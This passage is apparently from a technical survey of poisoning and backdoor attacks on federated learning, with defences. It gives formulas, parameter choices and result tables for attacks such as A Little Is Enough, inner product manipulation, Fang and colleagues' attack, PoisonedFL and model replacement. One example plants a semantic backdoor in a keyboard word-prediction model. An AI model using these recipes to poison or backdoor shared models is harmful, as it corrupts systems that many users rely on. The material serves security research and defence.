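
Within the range μⱼ ± zσⱼ the attacker is free to choose any vector, including one that contains a backdoor. In each round, Baruch and colleagues started from the estimated mean parameters and trained the model further with a loss of two parts:

Loss = α · L(backdoor) + (1 − α) · Σⱼ ((newⱼ − μⱼ) / (zσⱼ))²

The first part rewards the model for giving the attacker's label to the chosen inputs. The second penalizes each parameter's distance from the mean, mildly inside the permitted range and steeply outside it. The attacker then moves any parameter still outside the range to the nearest edge, and all the corrupt workers report the result. Because a backdoor should not disturb ordinary accuracy, Baruch and colleagues set both z and α to only 0.2, with 12 corrupt workers out of 51.

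They tried two kinds of backdoor. One was meant to make the model mislabel a single training image, and the other to make it label any picture as class 0 if the top-left 5 × 5 pixels were at full brightness. The single-image backdoor worked in more than 95% of cases throughout training, with or without a defence. The table gives the models' accuracy on ordinary images and, for the bright-pixel backdoor, the share of images with the bright pixels that the models labelled as class 0 (all in %).

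| Rule | MNIST, single image: accuracy | MNIST, pattern: accuracy / attacker's label | CIFAR-10, single image: accuracy | CIFAR-10, pattern: accuracy / attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 96.1 | 96.1 / – | 59.6 | 59.6 / – |
| Averaging | 95.4 | 96.0 / 36.9 | 58.4 | 59.1 / 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.4 | 95.3 / 100 | 57.9 | 55.6 / 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.3 | 95.2 / 100 | 54.4 | 52.5 / 95.1 |
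| Bulyan | 95.3 | 95.3 / 99.9 | 54.2 | 51.9 / 84.3 |

On MNIST, the pattern worked almost perfectly against all three robust rules, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by four to eight points. Baruch and colleagues think an operator training a model for a new task would not find this drop suspicious, because there would be no earlier figure to compare it with.

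Averaging again did best against the pattern. The 7.3% on CIFAR-10 is no better than chance with ten classes. But the result depends on the attacker's settings. With z = 1 and α = 0.5 on MNIST, the pattern worked every time under averaging, and the model still classified 95.6% of ordinary images correctly. The other rules lost more accuracy on ordinary images in that run.

### A step in the wrong direction

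Baruch and colleagues pushed the model by the same multiple of σ in every parameter, whichever way the gradient pointed. Xie and colleagues asked which direction harms training most. When the server takes a small step, the cost changes to

Q(x − γF) ≈ Q(x) − γ⟨g, F⟩

where g is the true gradient and F the aggregated update. The cost falls only if the scalar product ⟨g, F⟩ is positive. Many analyses of robust rules instead bound the distance between F and g, which is enough only while the gradient is longer than the bound. Suppose that a rule guarantees an error of at most 0.2. If the gradient is 1, the output is at least 0.8 and the server steps downhill. If the gradient is 0.1, an output of −0.1 satisfies the guarantee and sends the server uphill. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum while the noise in the workers' estimates remains, so sooner or later the second case arises.

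Xie and colleagues therefore proposed a new criterion. A rule is tolerant in their sense if

⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0

whatever the Byzantine workers send. Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience already demands a positive scalar product, but Krum's guarantee of it lapses once the gradient becomes short.

Their example for the median has five workers and one parameter. Three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two attackers report −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way. The median still meets its guarantee, because −0.1 came from an honest worker, but the attackers' low values were enough to make it the lowest honest value.

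The theorem about the median generalizes this example to f Byzantine workers out of n = 2f + 1. The Byzantine workers all report less than the smallest honest value (or more than the largest, if the true slope is negative). The median is then the smallest honest value, which on average lies at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below the true slope. If every coordinate of the gradient is smaller in size than that, the attackers can make the expected scalar product negative. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the limit is 0.29σ, which is conservative because the theorem covers every distribution with that variance. For normally distributed gradients, the smallest of 13 values lies 1.67σ below the mean on average, so the attack would work on larger gradients and therefore much earlier in training.

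An update far in the wrong direction would stand out to Krum, so the attackers stay close to the honest updates. They all send −εv̄, where v̄ is the average of the honest updates and ε is a small positive number. In another example, six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers report −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. Each attacker's neighbours are at distances 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.12, which gives a score of 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

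The theorem about Krum has a longer list of conditions. It assumes that n = 2f + 3, that no honest update is further from v̄ than the length of v̄, and that any two honest updates are at least β apart, with ε‖v̄‖ ≤ β. Krum then selects −εv̄ if the number of honest workers exceeds

2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2

### The experiment against the median and Krum

Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and minibatches of 50. They started each attack after training had made some progress and averaged the results of ten runs. Against the median, 12 workers sent −ε times the average of the 13 honest updates. Training failed at ε = 10 and at ε = 0.1. It stalled at ε = 0, when the attackers sent only zeros, because 12 zeros make the median zero in every coordinate where the honest workers disagree about the sign. The median withstood the attack at ε = −10, where the forged updates pointed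 the right way but were far too long.

In a test against Krum, 11 malicious workers sent the average of 14 honest updates multiplied by −ε. Training failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but Krum withstood the attack at ε = 10. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against updates that pointed opposite to the gradient, but they had made those updates very large, which explains why they did not notice the weakness.

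None of the successful attacks on Krum met the theorem's conditions. The experiment had 14 honest workers, but the theorem requires more than 884 at ε = 0.1, more than 52 at ε = 0.5 and more than 20 at ε = 1. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The proof is very conservative because it assigns the forged updates the largest distances that the conditions allow and the honest updates the smallest.

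Typical distances give a more realistic estimate. With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, Krum counts 12 neighbours. Ten of a forged update's neighbours are copies of itself at distance zero, so only two honest ones add to its score. An honest update has no copies. If L is the typical length of the error in an honest update, the forged score is about 2(L² + (1 + ε)²‖g‖²), and an honest score can reach 24L². The forged update wins if

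(1 + ε)‖g‖ < 3.3L

At ε = 0.5, the attack works once the gradient is less than 2.2 times as long as the noise. At ε = 10, the gradient has to be less than 0.3 times as long. So fourteen honest workers are enough if the gradients are noisy. The experiment is better evidence for the attack than the theorem is.

Averaging would again have done better than the robust rule. Eleven updates of −0.1v̄ and 14 honest ones average to 0.52v̄, so the model would still move in the right direction, at about half the speed. The 11 attackers would need ε above 1.27 to reverse the average.

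### New definitions of robustness

A rule that always returned zero would satisfy Xie and colleagues' criterion but learn nothing, and the run in which the median stalled shows that this is a practical concern. Most later definitions went back to measuring distance, but they tied the permitted error to how much the honest workers disagree.

Karimireddy and colleagues suppose that at most a fraction δ of the workers are Byzantine, and that the expected squared distance between any two honest updates is at most ρ². They call a rule robust if, for some constant c and all δ up to a limit δmax,

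E‖F − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²

where x̄ is the honest average. When there are no attackers, δ is zero and the rule has to return the exact average. The median fails this test. If an odd number of workers report +1 or −1 with equal probability, the median is always +1 or −1, while the average tends to zero. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that no rule can push the error below the order of δρ², because the server cannot know which workers are honest.

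A good rule is therefore not enough by itself. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method which judges each round in isolation keeps a permanent error under attack, proportional to δσ², even on simple bowl-shaped cost functions. The remedy is to reduce the disagreement in which the attackers hide. Each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients, called its momentum:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

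With β = 0.9 and independent noise, this reduces the spread between honest workers to less than a quarter of its original size, so attackers have to shrink their shift by the same factor to avoid standing out. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) instead compares workers on what they have reported over many rounds. Its tests include Baruch and colleagues' attack, which it calls the hardest in earlier work. After 100 rounds, honest workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart on this measure, and corrupt workers were at least 12.5 away from any honest one.

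*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) blames the success of both attacks on unrealistic assumptions in earlier proofs, such as noise that vanishes. Its own definition assumes nothing about how the updates arise. A rule is an (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for every set S of n − f updates,

‖F − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · max ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, with i and j in S

The condition covers every such set because any of them might be the honest one. No rule can have λ below f/(n − f). With n = 20 workers, f = 6 of them Byzantine, that limit is 0.43, while the paper's formulas give 2.3 for a variant of Krum, 3.2 for the trimmed mean and 5.3 for the median in a large model. Each of these rules provably converges when combined with momentum if fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. In the experiments, momentum alone or a robust rule alone did poorly against some attacks, and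 the two together worked best.

The definition that Bareilles and colleagues describe as currently accepted dates from 2023. It replaces the largest distance in S with the variance:

‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², summed over i in S

They compare Krum with Multi-Krum using the coefficient κ*, the smallest κ for which the inequality holds. A rule that satisfies the inequality also meets Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience.

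Even this definition permits the attack in *A Little Is Enough*. A shift of one σ in each of d parameters has a squared length of dσ², which is also the average squared distance of an honest update from the mean. A rule that adopts the forged vector in every round could therefore have κ = 1, and Krum's κ* for 20 workers, six of them bad, is at least 1.8. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that the usual definition hides how the error grows with the number of parameters, and proposes replacing the total variance with the largest variance in any single direction. When the noise is about equal in all directions, this shrinks the permitted error by a factor of up to √d. A forged vector that is off by σ in each of a million parameters is 1,000σ from the mean in one direction, far more than such a definition would allow.

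All these definitions take f as known, but an operator has to guess it. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that guessing too high raises the lower bound on κ. Suppose that f̂ workers report 1 and the rest report 0. A rule built to withstand f̂ attackers must return 0, because those f̂ workers might all be Byzantine. If only f workers are Byzantine, some of the 1s are honest, so κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, κ is at least 0.5 for a rule built to withstand six attackers, compared with 0.125 for a rule built to withstand two.

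The older condition on direction is still used alongside the new definitions. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) still calls Blanchard and colleagues' definition the most widely used. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) relaxes that definition but still requires the aggregated update to point broadly along the true gradient. It acknowledges that the constants involved are hard to estimate in practice because they depend on the unknown true gradient and on the attack.

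### How current rules fare against the two attacks

Karimireddy and colleagues ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and a deeper network, ResNet-20. Without momentum, every rule lost substantial accuracy to Baruch and colleagues' attack, including Karimireddy and colleagues' own rule, centred clipping, which shortens any update that lies too far from the previous round's result and then averages. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to training without attackers under both attacks. The number of attackers it withstood is unclear because, for Baruch and colleagues' attack, the main text gives five corrupt workers and the appendix gives 11. The appendix also gives z ≈ 1.06, which the corrected formula yields only for 11.

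Both attacks have become standard tests. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) runs them with ten honest workers and one, three or five Byzantine ones. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) counts them among four state-of-the-art attacks. It computes z from the numbers of workers, as Baruch and colleagues did, but for the attack by Xie and colleagues it searches in each round for the multiple of the honest average that does the most damage. It measures damage by the distance between the server's output and the honest average, rather than by the scalar product that Xie and colleagues considered decisive.

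No rule is best against both Baruch and colleagues' attack and inner product manipulation. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) compares several rules on unequal data under six attacks. Two older rules, Huber and MCA, were at or near the top against Baruch and colleagues' attack, and the paper's new rule was close behind. The new rule did better than the others against inner product manipulation with many attackers. It also had the best result when each rule was judged by the attack that hurt it most, which is the fairer measure for a server that cannot know which attack it will face.

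When workers hold different data, their honest updates vary more, which makes forged updates harder to detect. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested seven attacks against nine defences on CIFAR-10, split so unevenly that a worker might see only some of the ten classes. With Krum as the defence, accuracy averaged only 26–28%. Their own defence uses past rounds to learn the directions honest training usually takes, and rejects updates that depart from them. It did well against several attacks that leave those directions, but gave no consistent advantage against updates of the form μ − cσ, the form used in *A Little Is Enough*.

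## What does an attacker gain by tailoring updates to the rule or coordinating them over many rounds?

An attacker who keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones still has to decide how far to shift them and in which direction. Baruch and colleagues used a formula to set the distance, and Xie, Koyejo and Gupta tried a few multiples of the honest average. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) instead had the attacker solve an optimization problem in every round, tailored to the server's aggregation rule.

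### Pushing against the direction of travel

Let w be the model that the server would compute in a given round without an attack, and w′ the model it computes with one. For each parameter j, let sⱼ be +1 if the parameter would have risen without the attack and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker picks the corrupt workers' models to maximize

s · (w − w′)

Suppose a model with two parameters would have moved by (0.3, −0.1) without an attack, so s = (1, −1). If the attack changes this move to (−0.2, 0.1), then w − w′ is (0.5, −0.2) and the score is 0.7. If the attack changes it to (0.8, −0.6), the model ends up further from where it should be than in the first case, but the score is −1 because both parameters moved further in their original directions. Fang and colleagues also tried maximizing plain distance. On MNIST, this left the error rate at 10% under the trimmed mean and 12% under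 the median, no worse than without an attack. Maximizing the score, which takes the signs into account, raised the error rates to 52% and 29%. Both versions of the attack succeeded against Krum.

Krum applies a single worker's model, so the attacker only has to get one forged model chosen. To build it, the attacker takes the model the server has just sent out and moves every parameter by the same amount λ against s. The other corrupt workers send near-copies, which give the forged model close neighbours. With 100 workers, 20 of them corrupt, Krum scores the forged model by adding up its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. Nineteen of these are near-copies, so only the 59 honest models add much to the score. To choose λ, the attacker starts from a computed upper bound and halves it until Krum picks the forged model in simulation.

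An attacker needs no search against the trimmed mean. If a parameter would have risen, all the corrupt workers report values just below the lowest honest one. The rule discards the 20 lowest values, which are all forged, and the 20 highest, which are all honest. It then averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the result lies about 0.42σ below their mean. The same forged values pull the median down by about 0.31σ.

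All this assumes full knowledge, meaning that the attacker sees every honest model. With partial knowledge, it sees only the models its own workers would have sent honestly, and it estimates s from their average. For a neural network on MNIST with 100 workers, this gave the right sign for 76% of the parameters, so about a quarter of the attacker's changes helped training. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker then reports values three to four standard deviations from its estimated mean, which are probably more extreme than any honest value. Against Krum, it simulates the rule using its own workers' honest models in place of everyone's, and adds forged copies until Krum picks one.

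The experiments used 100 workers, 20 of them corrupt. The data was deliberately uneven, with half of the examples of each class going to one group of workers. The table gives error rates in % without an attack, with an attacker who has partial knowledge, and with one who has full knowledge.

| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 14 / 72 / 80 | 12 / 23 / 52 | 13 / 19 / 29 |
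| MNIST, neural network | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue from cancer patients) | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin (30 cell measurements) | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

Krum's 90% error on Fashion-MNIST is no better than guessing among the ten classes. On the image data, the attacks damage Krum most, probably because a forged model replaces the whole global model when Krum picks it, while the other rules mix in honest values. Bulyan runs Krum first, and its error rose from 14% to 36% when an attacker with partial knowledge reused the attack on Krum. Random models drawn with the same mean and spread as the honest ones did little damage in most of these tests, so most of the effect comes from the attacker's choice of direction.

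Fang and colleagues saw no unusual jump in training error that would alert an operator to roll the model back. The error kept falling until the model converged. Keeping the best model of the whole run, rather than the last one, helped somewhat, but the partial-knowledge attack still raised the neural network's error on MNIST from 6% to 11% under the median and from 10% to 69% under Krum.

### When the attacker guesses the rule wrong

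An attacker who does not know the rule can tailor its models to one rule and hope that they work against another. For logistic regression on MNIST, with partial knowledge, the error rates in % were:

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Tailored to Krum | 70 | 15 | 18 |
| Tailored to the trimmed mean | 14 | 25 | 20 |

Much of the damage depends on knowing which aggregation rule the server uses. The attack on the trimmed mean also works against the median, which is vulnerable to the same values, but Krum rejects it completely.

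Fang and colleagues also tried two defences for a server that holds a few clean examples (100 in their tests). For each worker's model, the server computes the combined model with and without it and compares the two on the clean examples. It then drops the f models that do the most harm and applies its usual rule to the rest. One defence measures harm by the error rate and the other by the loss, which also depends on how confident the model is in its predictions.

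The loss-based filter cancelled the attack on the trimmed mean, bringing the error from 23% back to 12%. Against the attack on Krum, it reduced the error only from 72% to 58%, and both filters together reduced it to 48%. The difference is probably because the forged models in the Krum attack are near-copies of each other. If the server leaves one out, Krum can pick another, so no single forged model appears to do any harm. The filters can also drop honest models. Under the median, they raised the error under the Krum-tailored attack from 17% to about 20%.

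The attack is still a standard test for new defences. *PoCQ* (2026) tests its defence for learning without a server against a version in which the attacker has its own copy of the defence and sees every honest update in the round.

### A finer search and a better direction

Halving λ until Krum accepts it can leave the attacker with little more than half the step it could have taken. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced this search with a finer one and let the attacker choose among several directions. Every forged update in their framework has the form

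ḡ + γp

where ḡ is the average of the honest updates the attacker knows, p is a fixed direction and γ says how far to go. The attacker tries a large γ, goes down if the attack fails and up if it succeeds, and halves the step each time until γ settles. Against Krum, success means that Krum picks the forged update. Against Multi-Krum and Bulyan, it means that all the forged updates survive the selection. For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker looks for the γ that puts the server's result furthest from ḡ.

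The candidates for p are the direction opposite to ḡ, the reversed signs of ḡ, and the negated standard deviations of the honest updates. No candidate worked best in every case. On MNIST under Krum, the direction opposite to ḡ raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the reversed signs lowered it by 24.1. An attacker cannot wait until training ends to learn which candidate works best, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had it test them on a small simulated system, for instance one with 20 honest workers and four corrupt ones. The candidate that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most in the real run.

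They also designed two attacks for someone who does not know the server's aggregation rule. Both exploit the fact that a server can hardly reject an update that is no farther from the others than honest updates are. Min-Max uses the largest γ that keeps the forged update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum uses the largest γ that keeps the sum of squared distances from the forged update to the honest ones no greater than the largest such sum for any honest update.

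If the noise were equal and independent in every parameter, both limits would allow a shift of about one σ per parameter. With ten of 50 workers corrupt, the *A Little Is Enough* formula gives a shift of only 0.25σ, or 0.47σ in the formula's original version.

The next table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered the accuracy of an AlexNet network trained on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 50 workers were corrupt, and the attacker could not see the honest workers' updates.

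| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Fang and colleagues (rule known) | New tailored attack (rule known) | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 11.8 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

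The new tailored attack did two to four times as much damage as the older one. Knowing the rule did not always help. Against Bulyan, both attacks that ignore the rule did more damage than the one designed for it, which shows that the tailored search does not find the worst case. Seeing the honest updates raised the damage only from 45.0 to 45.8 points against the trimmed mean, but from 34.6 to 45.6 against Bulyan.

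On MNIST the damage was much smaller. The new attack lowered accuracy by 10.6 points under the trimmed mean and 4.1 under the median, and the older one lowered it by less than two under either. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave their workers IID data and reported the best model of each run. Both choices favour the defender, which may explain why these results look inconsistent with the error rates that Fang and colleagues reported for the same images. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made the data uneven, all the attacks did more damage.

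They also claimed to have broken the filters that test each model on clean examples. If the attacker sends enormous updates, the robust rule inside the filter removes them all, whichever update the server leaves out for the test. The forged updates therefore look as harmless as the honest ones, and some pass. In the experiments, this reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on every dataset. The argument seems to depend on the server averaging whatever passes the filter. Fang and colleagues had the server apply the robust rule again at that stage, and a trimmed mean that still removed 20 values at each end would discard the enormous updates.

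The divide-and-conquer defence relies on the forged updates all deviating in the same direction. The server picks a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and discards the updates that lie furthest out in that direction. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the strongest attack reduced accuracy by 6.1 points under this defence, compared with 36.8 points under the best earlier rule. The attacks tested included one that the defence's designers had tailored to it.

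### Why a rule without memory cannot win

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that rules that use only the current round's updates are left with a permanent error. The error arises because, in any single round, a small bias can look like the noise in honest updates.

Suppose a server with 20 workers receives about 18 reports of 0 and two reports of 10 in every round. All the workers may be honest, each reporting 10 about one time in ten because its examples vary so much, in which case the true slope is 1. Alternatively, 18 honest workers may always report 0 while two Byzantine workers always report 10, in which case the true slope is 0. A rule that uses only the current round's numbers gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, however long training runs. A server that tracked who sent each report could tell the cases apart after a few rounds, because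 the reports of 10 would come from many different workers in the first case and always from the same two in the second.

The theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the workers' names are shuffled in each round, including Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. The lasting error is larger on flatter cost functions, where only a weak slope pulls the model back.

Momentum lets the server use past gradients without storing them, because each worker sends a running average of its own gradients. With β = 0.9 in the example, an honest worker that reports 10 one time in ten now sends 1, give or take 0.7, while a Byzantine worker that always reports 10 still sends 10. The median of the 20 values is now a little under 1 when everyone is honest and 0 when two workers are Byzantine, so it is nearly right in both cases.

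With momentum and a rule that meets their definition of robustness, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient over T rounds shrinks roughly as

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

where δ is the Byzantine share. The error now goes to zero, but the attackers slow training down. With 20 workers, two of them bad, the sum in the second bracket is 0.15 instead of 0.05, so reaching the same accuracy takes about three times as many rounds. Adding honest workers shrinks only the term 1/n. The formula also leaves out constants, which are large: for centred clipping, the proof allows at most 10% bad workers and has a constant of 4,000.

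Momentum also requires the bad workers to stay the same throughout training. If the attacker can corrupt different workers in each round, knowing which worker sent an update doesn't help the server, and the impossibility result applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is easy for hospitals. Momentum offers little protection in the largest federated systems, where a phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average.

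Attackers can also use information from earlier rounds. Centred clipping measures every update from the previous round's result, which anyone who sees two successive models can roughly work out. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack on this rule. In *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the attacker extrapolates from past global models to predict the next one. The attacker retrains the predicted model to be inaccurate, then shrinks the change until it is no larger than an honest worker's. The attacker can also aim for a chosen loss of accuracy, for instance to make a competitor's service slightly worse without anyone noticing. The method needs real training data on the corrupt workers.

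### Fake clients with no data

Breaking into thousands of phones is expensive, but one computer can simulate many phones. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) therefore studies an attacker who joins the system with fake clients. The fake clients have no training data, and the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule or any honest update. It sees only the global model that the server sends out each round.

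The attacker picks a useless model w_bad at the start, for example one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends

λ(w_bad − x(t))

which points from the current model to the useless one. The factor λ was a million in the experiments, though any value of 1 or more worked about as well against the trimmed mean, which again discards honest values along with the forged ones.

Under plain averaging, adding fake clients equal to 1% of the 1,000 genuine ones reduced the model to guessing. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by 32% with 10% fake clients and by 49% with 25%. Two simpler attacks, which sent random noise or the reverse of the last global change, lowered it by at most 4% with 10% fake clients. When the server limited the length of each update before applying the trimmed mean, the best accuracy it could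 reach under attack on Fashion-MNIST by tuning that limit was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack.

Cao and Gong suspected that the simpler attacks failed because they pushed the model in different directions from round to round. They thought the same might be true of attacks that solve a new optimization problem each round, including the one by Fang and colleagues.

### PoisonedFL: the same direction in every round

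Xie, Fang and Gong tested this suspicion in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They trained on MNIST under the trimmed mean, with one fake client for every five genuine ones, and counted how many parameters the attacker pushed in the opposite direction from the round before.

The attack by Fang and colleagues reversed around 10% of its pushes on the model's parameters in each round for nearly 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The share then rose above 40%, and the model recovered. An attack that always opposes honest training has to reverse whenever honest training does, which happens constantly near a minimum. MPAF has a fixed target but still reversed more than 35% of its pushes in every round, because its push on a parameter changes sign whenever the parameter passes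 the target value.

Reversals are costly for the attacker, because pushes that keep changing sign mostly cancel, just as honest noise does.

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie, Fang and Gong built on this finding, never turns. It does not even try to oppose the honest direction, since moving a model far enough in any random direction ruins it. The attacker draws a random sign for every parameter before the attack and keeps these signs throughout. In each round it decides only on the sizes:

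1. To make the forged update resemble honest ones, it takes the last change in the global model and subtracts its own previous update, scaled to the same length. The sizes of the remaining entries show roughly which parameters honest clients are changing most.
2. It makes the forged update c times as long as the last global change, with c = 8 at first.
3. It checks in how many parameters the global model has moved the attacker's way over the last 50 rounds. If the number is no higher than chance would explain, a defence has probably been filtering out the updates, and the attacker multiplies c by 0.7 (but never goes below 0.5).

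The check is very sensitive. In a model with a million parameters, chance would produce about 500,000 matches, and about 501,200 are enough to pass at the 1% significance level the attack uses. The attacker can therefore tell whether any of its influence is getting through without knowing what the defence is.

The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, a share that other researchers consider unrealistic, and the server picked 10% of the clients in each round. The experiments covered Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and five other defences. Norm Bound limits the length of each update. FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes from its own clean data. FLAME filters and clips suspicious updates. FLCert trains several models on different groups of clients and lets them vote. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. The table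 gives error rates in % on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%.

| Defence | No attack | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 34.8 | 90.0 |
| Median | 34.5 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| Norm Bound | 35.0 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| FLTrust | 34.8 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 88.8 |
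| FLAME | 37.5 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 37.0 | 80.1 |
| FLCert | 37.9 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 61.6 | 90.0 |
| FLDetector | 34.5 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 90.0 |

The first two attacks used access to all the honest updates, and Fang and colleagues' attack also used knowledge of the rule. PoisonedFL used neither. Across five datasets and the eight defences, it did more damage than any of the seven earlier attacks in 32 of 40 cases and less than the best of them in two. Its weakest result was on Purchase under FLAME, where the error rose only from 12% to 28%. On CIFAR-10, 5% fake clients were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

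FLDetector fails because it looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent, and the fake clients' updates are very consistent. The eight defences do not include worker momentum or centred clipping, which were designed for attacks that build up over time. It is hard to predict how well these two would work when clients take part in only one round in ten.

Xie, Fang and Gong tested three defences designed against PoisonedFL. In the first, the server counts how often the signs in each client's updates change between rounds and uses the counts to split the clients into two clusters. This caught the fake clients until the attacker began flipping about 8% of its signs at random, giving the flipped entries almost no weight. The second looks for clients whose updates are nearly identical, and it failed once the attacker added enough random noise to each fake client's update. The third shrinks the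 model's total movement since the start of training to a fixed length. This lowered the error, but not enough, because the model had still moved in the wrong direction.

PoisonedFL's fake clients must share one set of signs. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes this requirement. Its attackers have a common goal but exchange no messages, see no other client's update and know nothing about the defence. On six datasets, the attack bypassed eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

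## How can one participant plant a hidden behaviour in the shared model?

Most of the attacks described so far make the whole model worse, but a backdoor leaves the model's ordinary accuracy intact. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that one participant can plant a backdoor in a single round. Their method, which they call model replacement, uses the same algebra that lets one Byzantine worker dictate an average, but uses it to replace the shared model with a complete working model that already contains the backdoor.

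Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted what they call semantic backdoors, which respond to ordinary, unmodified inputs. For example, an image classifier labels cars with racing stripes as birds, or a phone keyboard completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". These backdoors work in every copy of the model without further effort by the attacker.

### Replacing the model

The attacker could simply train on a mixture of correct and mislabelled examples and submit the result, as an honest participant would. The server then computes

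x(t+1) = x(t) + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − x(t))

Here n is the total number of participants, the sum runs over the m participants selected for the round, Lᵢ is the model that participant i returns, and η is the server's learning rate. When η = n/m, the new model is the plain average of the returned models. Each participant's change is weighted by only η/n, so a lone attacker moves the shared model only slightly toward the attacker's version, and honest participants' training soon undoes the change.

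Suppose instead that the attacker has trained a model X that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. To make the server's next model equal X, the attacker puts X on the left of the formula and solves for its own submission L̃:

L̃ = x(t) + (n/η) · (X − x(t)) − Σ (Lᵢ − x(t)), summed over the honest participants

The attacker does not know the last sum. Near convergence, however, the honest changes mostly reflect the quirks of each participant's data and largely cancel, so the attacker can leave them out:

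L̃ ≈ x(t) + (n/η) · (X − x(t))

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, n = 100 and η = 1, so the attacker multiplies its change by 100. Suppose a parameter is 2.00 and the attacker wants it to be 2.03. Submitting 2.03 would move it only to 2.0003, because the server adds a hundredth of the difference. The attacker instead submits 2.00 + 100 × 0.03 = 5.00, and the server gets 2.00 + 3.00/100 = 2.03. The nine honest participants in the round have little effect. If their changes add up to 0.1 instead of zero, the result is 2.031.

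The approximation is worse early in training because the honest models are all still learning the same common patterns. Their changes are therefore similar and add up to a large total.

An attacker who does not know n or η can raise the scaling factor each round and check whether the backdoor appears in the global model. The factor does not need to be exact. In the word-prediction tests, factors below 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, and factors above 100 did not break the model.

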